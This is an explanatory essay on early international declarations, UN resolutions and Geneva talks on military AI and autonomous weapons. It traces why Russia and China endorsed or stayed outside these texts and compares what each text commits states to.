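# Why Russia and China stayed outside early international rules on military AI, and the argument that a race rules out restraint

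## The first international rules on military AI, and who joined them

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from scheduling supply convoys and sifting satellite images to choosing targets. No treaty deals specifically with it. Governments have instead produced a handful of texts without legal force, almost all since February 2023. These are declarations from a series of summits, a declaration that the United States launched and invited others to join, and resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. Older and slower talks in Geneva cover one part of the subject, weapons that pick their own targets, and could in principle end in a treaty. Russia has not endorsed any of the summit declarations or the American one. China's record is more mixed, and the United States' record has also been mixed since late 2025.

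### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments have never agreed on a definition of artificial intelligence. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), loosely describes it as systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level that would seem to need human intelligence. Its examples of military and security use include software that supports commanders' decisions, counter-piracy patrols and border security. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 2025 what they expected from the technology, they added cyber defence, logistics, training, peacekeeping and threat detection, so most of the uses named have little to do with firing weapons.

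"Autonomous weapon system" is a much narrower term than "military AI". It means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone released over a stretch of road to find and strike tanks by itself is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that an operator steers on to a tank is not, even if advanced software steadies its camera. Software that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is military AI and may affect who gets killed, but it is not an autonomous weapon, so a rule on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

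UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but governments disagree about the word "lethal". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word during the 2025 talks. Most other governments wanted to remove it. They argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and that the word might exempt systems that only injure people or destroy property. Governments also disagree about the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, because a looser definition might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others,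 reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute both disputes to each state's interest in how many of its own weapons a future agreement would cover.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. The states in the Geneva talks agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can hold a machine to account. Human control means that people direct, supervise or can stop a weapon, and the states disagree about how much of it the law already requires. Austria and Pakistan interpret existing law as requiring human control. The United States accepts control and judgment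 as useful guidance for obeying the law but denies that they are legal duties in themselves. This disagreement leads to the one about new rules, because a government that thinks existing law is sufficient sees less need for a treaty.

### What an endorsement commits a state to

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. If one of them breaks it, the others can accuse it of breaking international law, and some treaties also provide for inspections or a complaints procedure. A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. All 193 members can vote on it and it passes by majority, but even the governments that vote for it have no legal duty to follow it. A political declaration is looser still, because one or a few governments draft it and it applies only to those that choose to sign.

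Resolutions of this kind and political declarations both create non-binding norms, which are rules that states endorse politically, with no legal duty to follow them and no penalty for breaking them. An endorsing government does little more than say publicly that it shares the aims, though critics can later quote the text back at it. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported that participants in the first summit had underlined the need to put responsible military use of AI higher on the political agenda, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to give up any particular system.

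In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, researchers at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, treat endorsement of such a paper as a measure of how far states support any limits on military AI. The measure is rough. A government may stay away because it dislikes the content, the sponsors or the forum, and a missing signature doesn't show which.

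### Geneva, the summits and New York

The oldest of the three tracks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts. The current group received a three-year mandate in 2023. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the mandate was to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements for an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

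Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no state objects, so every party has a veto, whether it is Russia, the United States or a country with no such weapons. Since 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that he revises after each round. Support has grown for a two-tier design that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law and limit all the others. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research put the number in favour at over 70. Such growth might eventually decide the matter under majority rule, but under consensus it only adds pressure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the Geneva talks of November 2026 produced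 "no firm commitment to rein them in".

Impatient governments began a second track outside the UN. The Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the two-day summit, which produced a "Call to Action". The official list of the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 endorsers. A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with more than 60 endorsements. A third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, produced a "Pathways to Action". Of the 85 states that attended the third summit, only 40 had endorsed the outcome by the end of the month. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July.

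The United States introduced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in the same month as the Hague summit. The declaration contains ten measures. Its early supporters included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. By November 2023, 45 countries had joined, the South China Morning Post reported.

The General Assembly in New York came last. Every UN member has a seat there and no single state can block a text, which appeals to governments frustrated with the talks in Geneva. The Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them later, usually in December. Austria and a group of co-sponsors brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* quotes Egypt's delegate,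 who explained a vote in favour by saying that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people. A resolution on military AI more broadly reached the Assembly only in December 2024. It came from the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments behind REAIM.

So far the resolutions have mostly produced meetings and reports. The 2024 text on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The 2024 text on military AI led to a report by the Secretary-General, for which the Assembly asked specifically about uses other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 governments sent in their views, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that states have thought more about autonomous weapons than about other military uses of AI. The next resolution on military AI,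 in December 2025, scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a new text on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, and demanded that humans keep control and oversight of them.

Both series of resolutions continued in the autumn of 2026. The Korean government's information service announced the third annual adoption of the military AI resolution in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 163 votes for the other resolution in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

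### How Russia, China and the United States responded

| Text | Date | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | Launched February 2023 | Did not endorse | Declined | Launched it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Not invited | Declined | Endorsed |
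| Resolution 79/62, autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | Against | Abstained | For |
| Resolution 79/239, military AI | 24 December 2024 | Against | For | For |
| Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Resolution 80/58, military AI | 1 December 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
| Resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
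| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Declined | Declined |

The 2024 votes come from two official UN General Assembly records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the opponents of all three texts and the abstainers on two of them. China is in neither group for the military AI resolution, so it either voted in favour or was among the 16 members that cast no vote. China must have abstained on the nuclear resolution, because it was not among the nine opponents and RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

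The Dutch government's list for The Hague includes China as a full endorser of the first summit text. This contradicts the usual account, in which Russia and China refused the new rules while the United States and its partners accepted them. China declined the Seoul text in September 2024, but that December it voted for a resolution on the same subject from the same two sponsors. On autonomous weapons, it abstained in both years. These votes make it unlikely that China opposed all international discussion of military AI.

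Russia's entry for Seoul is blank because the organisers did not invite it, so the blank does not show that Russia rejected the text. The Assembly votes are better evidence of what Moscow wants, because Russia had a seat there and could choose freely. It voted against all five resolutions in the table. Few states joined it at first. Only North Korea also voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI, which 159 states supported.

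A year later, five states opposed the follow-up. One was the United States, which had voted for the earlier version, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, though it had endorsed both of its predecessors. That made it the first REAIM document that neither superpower endorsed. Of the 57 countries on the Hague list, 24 are missing from the A Coruña list, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all American allies on or near Russia's border. The A Coruña list has twelve new names, including Ukraine and Pakistan.

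## 2014 to 2022: Russian and Chinese positions before the first declarations

Before February 2023, Russia and China had no summit text or American declaration to accept or refuse. But both had submitted working papers to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and these papers show what each government wanted before a text's sponsor could influence its position. Russia opposed any new rules, binding or not. China supported a treaty, but it wanted to ban only the use of a weapon so extreme that few armies would have reason to build it.

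### Russia's objections to new rules

After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, about 30 states wanted to move the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. Russia thought more formal talks "premature" and was the only state to hint that it might block consensus, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moscow contemplates robot arms control* (2016). It did not block the decision, and the CCW's review conference created the group in December 2016.

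When the group first met, in November 2017, Russia said it would accept no ban, moratorium or regulation. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) quotes Russia's main reason, "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems". Russia added that civilian and military autonomy use the same technology, so limits on weapons might hold back useful civilian machines.

Five months later Russia (2018) presented the matter as a problem of definition. It wrote that some governments counted weapons already in service as autonomous, while others thought real autonomous weapons lay in the future, and that this led to "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Russia wanted a definition that would allow for future developments and make sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It did not want the definition to sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to the politics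 of a group of states. It also wanted to exclude drones and every highly automated system already in service, because it considered these accurate, lawful and worth keeping.

These conditions would leave almost nothing to regulate. Existing weapons would fall outside the definition because they were already in service, and future weapons would be too speculative to restrict. Russia had a point about the confusion, which governments still had not cleared up by 2025. But negotiators can settle a definition while they draft a treaty, and CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before those weapons came into wide use.

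Russia set out its position most fully in September 2021, in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*. It maintained that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting. It opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and considered even talks about "rules of conduct" premature. It agreed that humans must keep control of such weapons, but wanted each state to choose how, and said this need not mean operating them directly. It dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase many treaty supporters use, as having little to do with law and likely to politicise the talks.

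Russia also made a humanitarian case for autonomy. It argued that machines can reduce accidental attacks on civilians because they avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. It also listed the operator's ethical, religious and moral values as sources of error. Many supporters of a treaty want a person to make the decision to attack because a machine has no such values. However, Russia conceded that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, area and time of operation could make it more predictable and help it comply with the law. Such limits are central to the regulations that other states want, so Russia disagreed with those states less about whether the limits are useful than about whether they need to be agreed internationally.

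Many governments shared Russia's opposition to a treaty. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) lists France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States alongside Russia as explicit opponents of negotiating new law in April 2018. Russia's attitude to voluntary rules was more unusual. In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed non-binding principles and good practices (Anand and Puscas, 2023, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Russia had rejected work on rules of conduct six months earlier. It did so before any summit text or American declaration existed, so dislike of the sponsors cannot fully explain its later refusals.

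### Lost days in Geneva

On 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group opened a five-day session. Russia refused to let it meet in formal mode, arguing that sanctions made it harder for Russian experts to travel from Moscow and so discriminated against its delegation. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, reports that the dispute took up two of the five days, after which Russia allowed only informal discussion, with limited access for campaign groups. The group had only ten days of talks that year, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), so the dispute took up a fifth of them.

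The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, then held three virtual meetings in April and June, as Acheson recounts in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022). When the group met again from 25 to 29 July, delegates argued about how to describe the March session. Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to holding it informally. Almost every other participant had spent two days objecting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 9* (2022). Russia also wanted the report to recognise only the discussions of 25 and 26 July as substantive. Damico had proposed a short set of points for adoption, but Russia "effectively vetoed any progress", according to Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022).

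These accounts all come from organisations that campaign on autonomous weapons and had reason to be angry. They agree about the events, but they do not show that Russia alone kept the group from agreeing on a treaty, and the campaign itself blamed "the most militarized states" in general. Russia also did not cause every earlier delay. Participants in the 2017 meeting told Defense One that its Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, had kept the discussion on AI in general and away from definitions. One of them thought this suited Russia, even though Russia's stated complaint was the lack of a definition.

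In November 2022 the CCW's members told the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Anand and Puscas regard this as little more than an extension of the previous mandate.

### China's proposal to ban use but not development

By December 2016 China was asking for the kind of treaty that Russia rejected. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and considered them unable to judge whether an attack was proportionate. It expected them to make wars easier to start and therefore more frequent. It argued that national weapons reviews could not solve these problems because they differ from state to state and are not binding. China therefore supported a binding protocol on use, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Like Russia, though, it wanted a definition first, and it considered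 "meaningful human control" too vague.

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wished to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners added China to their list of countries in favour of a ban, which then stood at 26. Wareham reports that when the campaigners asked for details, the delegation replied that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production.

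Under a treaty that banned only use, a state could still design, test, manufacture and store the weapons. China had a respectable precedent in the blinding-laser protocol, which forbids use and transfer but not production. But a state with a full arsenal could abandon the rule on the first day of a war, which would give its rivals a reason to build arsenals of their own.

On the same day as the delegation's announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. The two announcements were compatible because China had left development out of its proposed ban.

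### The five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gave five basic features of an unacceptable weapon:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
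- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China said the list could be extended, but it suggested a legal ban only on weapons with all five features. It argued that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully.

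China's ban would cover little, as the example of a loitering munition shows. This is a flying weapon with a built-in warhead that waits over a chosen area until an operator or its own sensors find a target, and then attacks. PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) reproduces a description from the UN's disarmament office that covers both versions. If the sensors choose the target and no human intervenes after launch, the munition is lethal and autonomous. But it is possible to terminate if its crew can call off the attack by radio, it does not kill regardless of target if it searches for tanks, and it does not evolve if its software stays as the factory installed it. Such a munition has only two of the five features, so China's ban would not apply to it.

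The same munition without a radio link would fit neither of China's two categories. China required that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and nobody could suspend this one. The ban would not cover it either, because it would still not kill indiscriminately or evolve. The Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon would also exclude it, because that definition covers only unmanned equipment "that is not a munition".

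The weapons that China offered to ban would be of little use to an army, because a commander gains nothing from a machine that attacks regardless of target and cannot be stopped. Humanitarian law also already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China's 2022 offer reused a narrow definition from 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons* records that China used the same five features that year to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole.

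For weapons it considered acceptable, China supported training, exchanges between states and human involvement throughout a weapon's life, but wanted each country to decide on its own measures. Russia's position on this point was similar. The PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, counts China with Russia and India as opponents of any binding instrument. China's own papers contradict this, though the treaty they describe would have added almost no restrictions on China.

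### China's 2021 paper on military AI

China also made proposals about military AI beyond autonomous weapons. On 13 December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper to the CCW's review conference. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Li called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the foreign ministry asked states, and major powers above all, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It said that they should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, that weapons must remain under human control, and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. The ministry also asked for "self-restraint" in research and development, stricter regulation according to risk, and measures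 against the spread of the technology. It wanted the work to lead to "a universal international regime". According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li told the conference that great powers in particular "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems".

The ministry did not define restraint, name any system that states should give up or suggest how one state might check on another. It assumed that countries would keep developing advanced weapons for their defence. A country that trails the United States loses little by giving up "absolute" advantage. The ministry also called on states to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and to stop overstretching the idea of national security. It named no country, but American restrictions on technology exports to China fit the description.

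China's position was vague, but it went well beyond Russia's. Russia had declined even to discuss rules of conduct that September, while China asked for rules on all military AI and was willing to start with ethical norms. In November 2022 China followed up with a paper on AI ethics, as China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) records. Because China already wanted general norms of this sort, it could endorse the Hague text three months later without changing its position.

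### What the armed forces were building

China's army was meanwhile preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes this as a step beyond "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and shared information. In intelligentised warfare, AI and automation drive command, intelligence and combat. The army intends to advance both kinds of modernisation in parallel towards its centenary in 2027, with 2035 as a further milestone. At the Communist Party congress of October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Chinese analysts hope that AI will let the army "overtake on the curve", meaning pass the United States at a turning point in technology.

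This ambition is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the 2021 paper, but it breaks none of the specific limits that China proposed, which would not have covered command software, reconnaissance or a swarm that its operators could stop. China may still have wanted restraint from others. Yuan describes Chinese fears that American AI could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and so weaken its ability to retaliate.

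Russia's programmes were also under way before the formal talks began. In 2014 Russia adopted two concepts for military robots, one running to 2025 and the other to 2030. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) describes the projects and institutions behind them, including Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle, and Udar, an unmanned tank. ERA, a military technology park, opened in 2018 and gained an AI laboratory a year later, and the defence ministry set up an AI department in 2021.

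In July 2022, the month of the second failed session in Geneva, the Russian government adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The document appears to be classified. Outsiders know it exists because the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov spoke about it at the UN, in a speech that Zysk cites, but they cannot tell whether it sets any limits.

These programmes weaken the argument that there was nothing yet to regulate. By 2017 the arms maker Kalashnikov was marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, told Defense One that Russian companies seemed to be racing to develop what their government considered too hypothetical to discuss. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian armed forces, thought the official position was more sincere than this suggested, because Russians were themselves unsure how AI-driven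 robots would work in battle. Marketing claims are also poor evidence of what a weapon can do. Zysk finds that corruption, the loss of specialists and dependence on foreign electronics have left Russia's abilities far short of its plans.

Analysts suggest that Russia opposed limits partly to catch up with its rivals, although it did not give this reason in its working papers of 2018 and 2021. Zysk thinks Moscow feared that restrictions would slow its development of AI and leave it further behind. Bendett puts more weight on Russia's general insistence on sovereignty and its resistance to an order led by the United States. Both explanations may be true, but weakness alone would not explain Russia's opposition, because a state that is behind could gain from limits on its stronger rivals if it trusted them to comply.

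### The 11 guiding principles of 2019

Russia and China did accept one international text in these years. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed 11 guiding principles by consensus. It had agreed on ten of them in 2018 and then added the one on interaction between humans and machines. In summary, they are:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any lethal autonomous ones.
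2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. Interaction between humans and machines, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law.
4. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.
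5. States that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
6. They should also consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that the weapon spreads or that terrorists obtain it.
7. Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help armed forces comply with the law.
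9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them.
11. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

Comparing the principles with the two countries' own papers suggests why neither objected. The principles do not create new legal duties, and they do not define or ban any weapon. They restate humanitarian law, which both countries already accepted in this field. They do not mention "meaningful human control", and the words "various forms" let each state choose its method of control, as Russia wanted. The principle on compliance with the law is compatible with Russia's claim that autonomy can spare civilians, and the one on peaceful uses protects the civilian research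 that both governments wanted to keep unrestricted. The last principle favours a forum where each has a veto.

The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* traces Russia's present opposition to new rules back to these principles. Other governments saw them as something to build on. Anand and Puscas record that France and Germany proposed in September 2021 to develop them into a framework of national measures. That month Russia declared its commitment to what the group had agreed between 2017 and 2019, and argued that existing law was enough.

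## 2023 and 2024: the first declarations, and how Russia and China came to be outside them

The Geneva talks had produced little since the 2019 principles. In February 2023, the Dutch and South Korean governments brought some 50 countries to The Hague, and three declarations appeared over the next nineteen months. China endorsed the first and declined the other two. Russia endorsed none of them, but the hosts of both summits had chosen not to invite it, so its absence from the summ declarations has a different cause from China's.

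### The Hague summit and the Call to Action

The hosts meant the summit to supplement the Geneva talks. Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, told reporters that it would cover other military uses, such as speeding up decisions and identifying legitimate targets. On the eve of the summit, Sterling and van den Berg (2023) reported in *Dutch host first summit on 'responsible' use of AI in the military* that it was unclear whether the participants would endorse even a weak statement of principles. They wrote that leading powers had so far avoided any limits for fear of putting themselves at a disadvantage.

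Dutch officials said they had invited China as a key player in technology and AI, according to AFP's *Killer AI* (2023). They left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, then almost a year old. At the summit, Hoekstra accused Russia of "violating humanitarian law in the most brutal way", SpaceWar reported.

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 numbered paragraphs. In the first sixteen, endorsers mostly acknowledge that AI may affect international stability, that it might reduce harm to civilians, and that nobody can foresee all its effects. A few of these paragraphs come closer to rules. Endorsers will "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They want safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That qualification could excuse very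 light oversight of a system that acts faster than its operator. They also affirm that military personnel should understand the systems they use, including possible biases, and that armed forces should collect, share and delete data lawfully.

The last nine paragraphs are the call itself. States should draw up national strategies and principles, pay for research and training, and exchange good practices. Companies should share their policies on responsible use, as far as security and trade secrets allow, and universities and think tanks should study the problems and propose solutions. The final paragraph invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join.

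The Call contains no ban, inspection, penalty or deadline, so a government could sign it and continue every programme it had. It does not name nuclear arms or humanitarian law, or use the word "weapon". Human rights experts and academics complained that it failed to deal with AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* quotes Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, as saying that it "paves the path for states to develop AI for military purposes" however they liked.

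In paragraph 8, endorsers recognise that a state may suffer "a military disadvantage" if it fails to adopt AI in time, and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. The first international text on military AI therefore included the fear of falling behind on which the race argument rests. China and the United States, the two strongest rivals, still endorsed the text, although it required very little of them.

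In his closing address, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), Hoekstra counted more than 60 endorsing countries, while the official list has 57. The endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission that would clarify how to define military AI and set conditions for governing it.

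China's delegate in The Hague, Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands, urged governments not to use AI in pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony" and wanted the United Nations to handle the subject, according to CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster. He also opposed artificial barriers to science and technology. These positions all repeated China's 2021 paper. Tan referred to that paper and its successor on ethics as China's contribution, according to SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. Although China preferred the UN, in February 2023 it endorsed a text that two American allies had drafted outside it.

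### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own declaration at the same event, on 16 February. TechSpot quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, as saying, "We invite all states to join us". The early version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons that use AI, in line with Pentagon guidelines from the month before. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law rather than "tinker with political declarations", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023).

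The phrase is missing from the version that governments endorsed in November 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce that version with a commentary. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army who did not. The ten measures ask states to:

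1. Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles.
2. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help to protect civilians.
3. Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons.
4. Take active steps to minimise unintended bias.
5. Ensure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care.
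6. Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit.
7. Train the people who use or approve AI systems to know the systems' limits and not to trust them blindly.
8. Give every system an explicit, well-defined use and design it for that use.
9. Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and monitor systems that go on learning.
10. Put safeguards in place against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off.

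Endorsers also commit to carrying out the measures, making their support public and releasing "appropriate information" about what they have done. They agree to keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and encourage other countries to join.

The declaration is much more specific than the Call to Action. It calls for senior oversight, defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and the means to switch it off, all of which a defence ministry either has or lacks. But it does not prohibit any weapon or use, and it has no measure on nuclear arms. Endorsers also could not check on one another. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on auditing concerns only a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to look. A state that ignored all ten measures would face no penalty, and the others might never find out, because each government decides what information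 is appropriate to release.

Much of the declaration's content came from American practice. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and note that it closely resembles one of NATO's. They cite the reviews required by a Pentagon directive as an example of senior oversight. Most autonomous weapons must pass these reviews before they are developed and again before they are fielded. The United States would therefore have had little to change, while joining would have meant China announcing that its army would implement principles based partly on its main rival's rules.

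Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements of the US-led declaration on 1 November, and 45 countries had joined by 13 November. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the figure at 47 shortly afterwards. Russia is not on the U.S. State Department's list of endorsing countries (2023), and Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* described China as "notably absent". The analysts Wang consulted thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

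That reading fits the declaration only in part, because the ten measures limit very few options. In 2022 China had itself proposed that people should be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. That is stricter than the tenth measure, which mentions switching a system off only as one example of a safeguard. China may still have disliked having to report on how its army was carrying out the measures. It may also have disliked the group of states behind the declaration. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of endorsing states, 54 by then, in March 2024, and they planned three working groups under American, Austrian, Bahraini, Canadian and Portuguese chairs. Only the endorsing states decide on new measures, so a state that joins late has to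 accept what the others have already written.

### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

Ninety-six countries sent government representatives to the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, according to Lee in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore co-hosted it with South Korea. DW reported that about 30 of the governments present, including China's, did not back the outcome. Russia was again not invited, for the same reason as in 2023.

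The Blueprint has 20 paragraphs in three parts (REAIM, 2024). In the first, on peace and security, endorsers recognise that military AI risks an arms race, miscalculation and escalation. They name five uses as deserving particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, systems that support combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. They also want human control over nuclear weapons, and "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors.

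The second part covers how to put responsible use into practice. Endorsers affirm that military AI must comply with international law and stress the need for national strategies and legislation. They accept six principles: AI should be ethical and human-centred; its use must be lawful; responsibility can never pass to machines; safeguards should make systems reliable; humans should stay appropriately involved, with measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force"; and personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. They encourage legal reviews of new systems and measures to build confidence between states. They add that none of this should hamper research, development or experimentation.

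The last part covers future talks, help for developing countries and the relation to other initiatives. Endorsers "commit" three times in the document, twice to further dialogue and once to cooperation on building knowledge and skills. The word "verification" may mislead readers used to arms control, because no endorser agreed to let another state check its military AI. In one place the word means that engineers should check whether software works as intended, and in another that AI could help monitor compliance with other agreements.

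| | Call to Action (2023) | Political Declaration (November 2023) | Blueprint (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's response | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| Human role | Responsibility and oversight | Trained personnel, human chain of command | Judgement and control over the use of force |
| Humanitarian law | Not named | Named, with legal reviews | Named, with legal reviews |
| Weapons | Not mentioned | Included in senior oversight | Among five uses needing attention |
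| Testing | Warning against adoption without enough of it | Throughout a system's life | Subject for further discussion |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Human control |
| Keeping military AI from irresponsible actors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Control and security measures |
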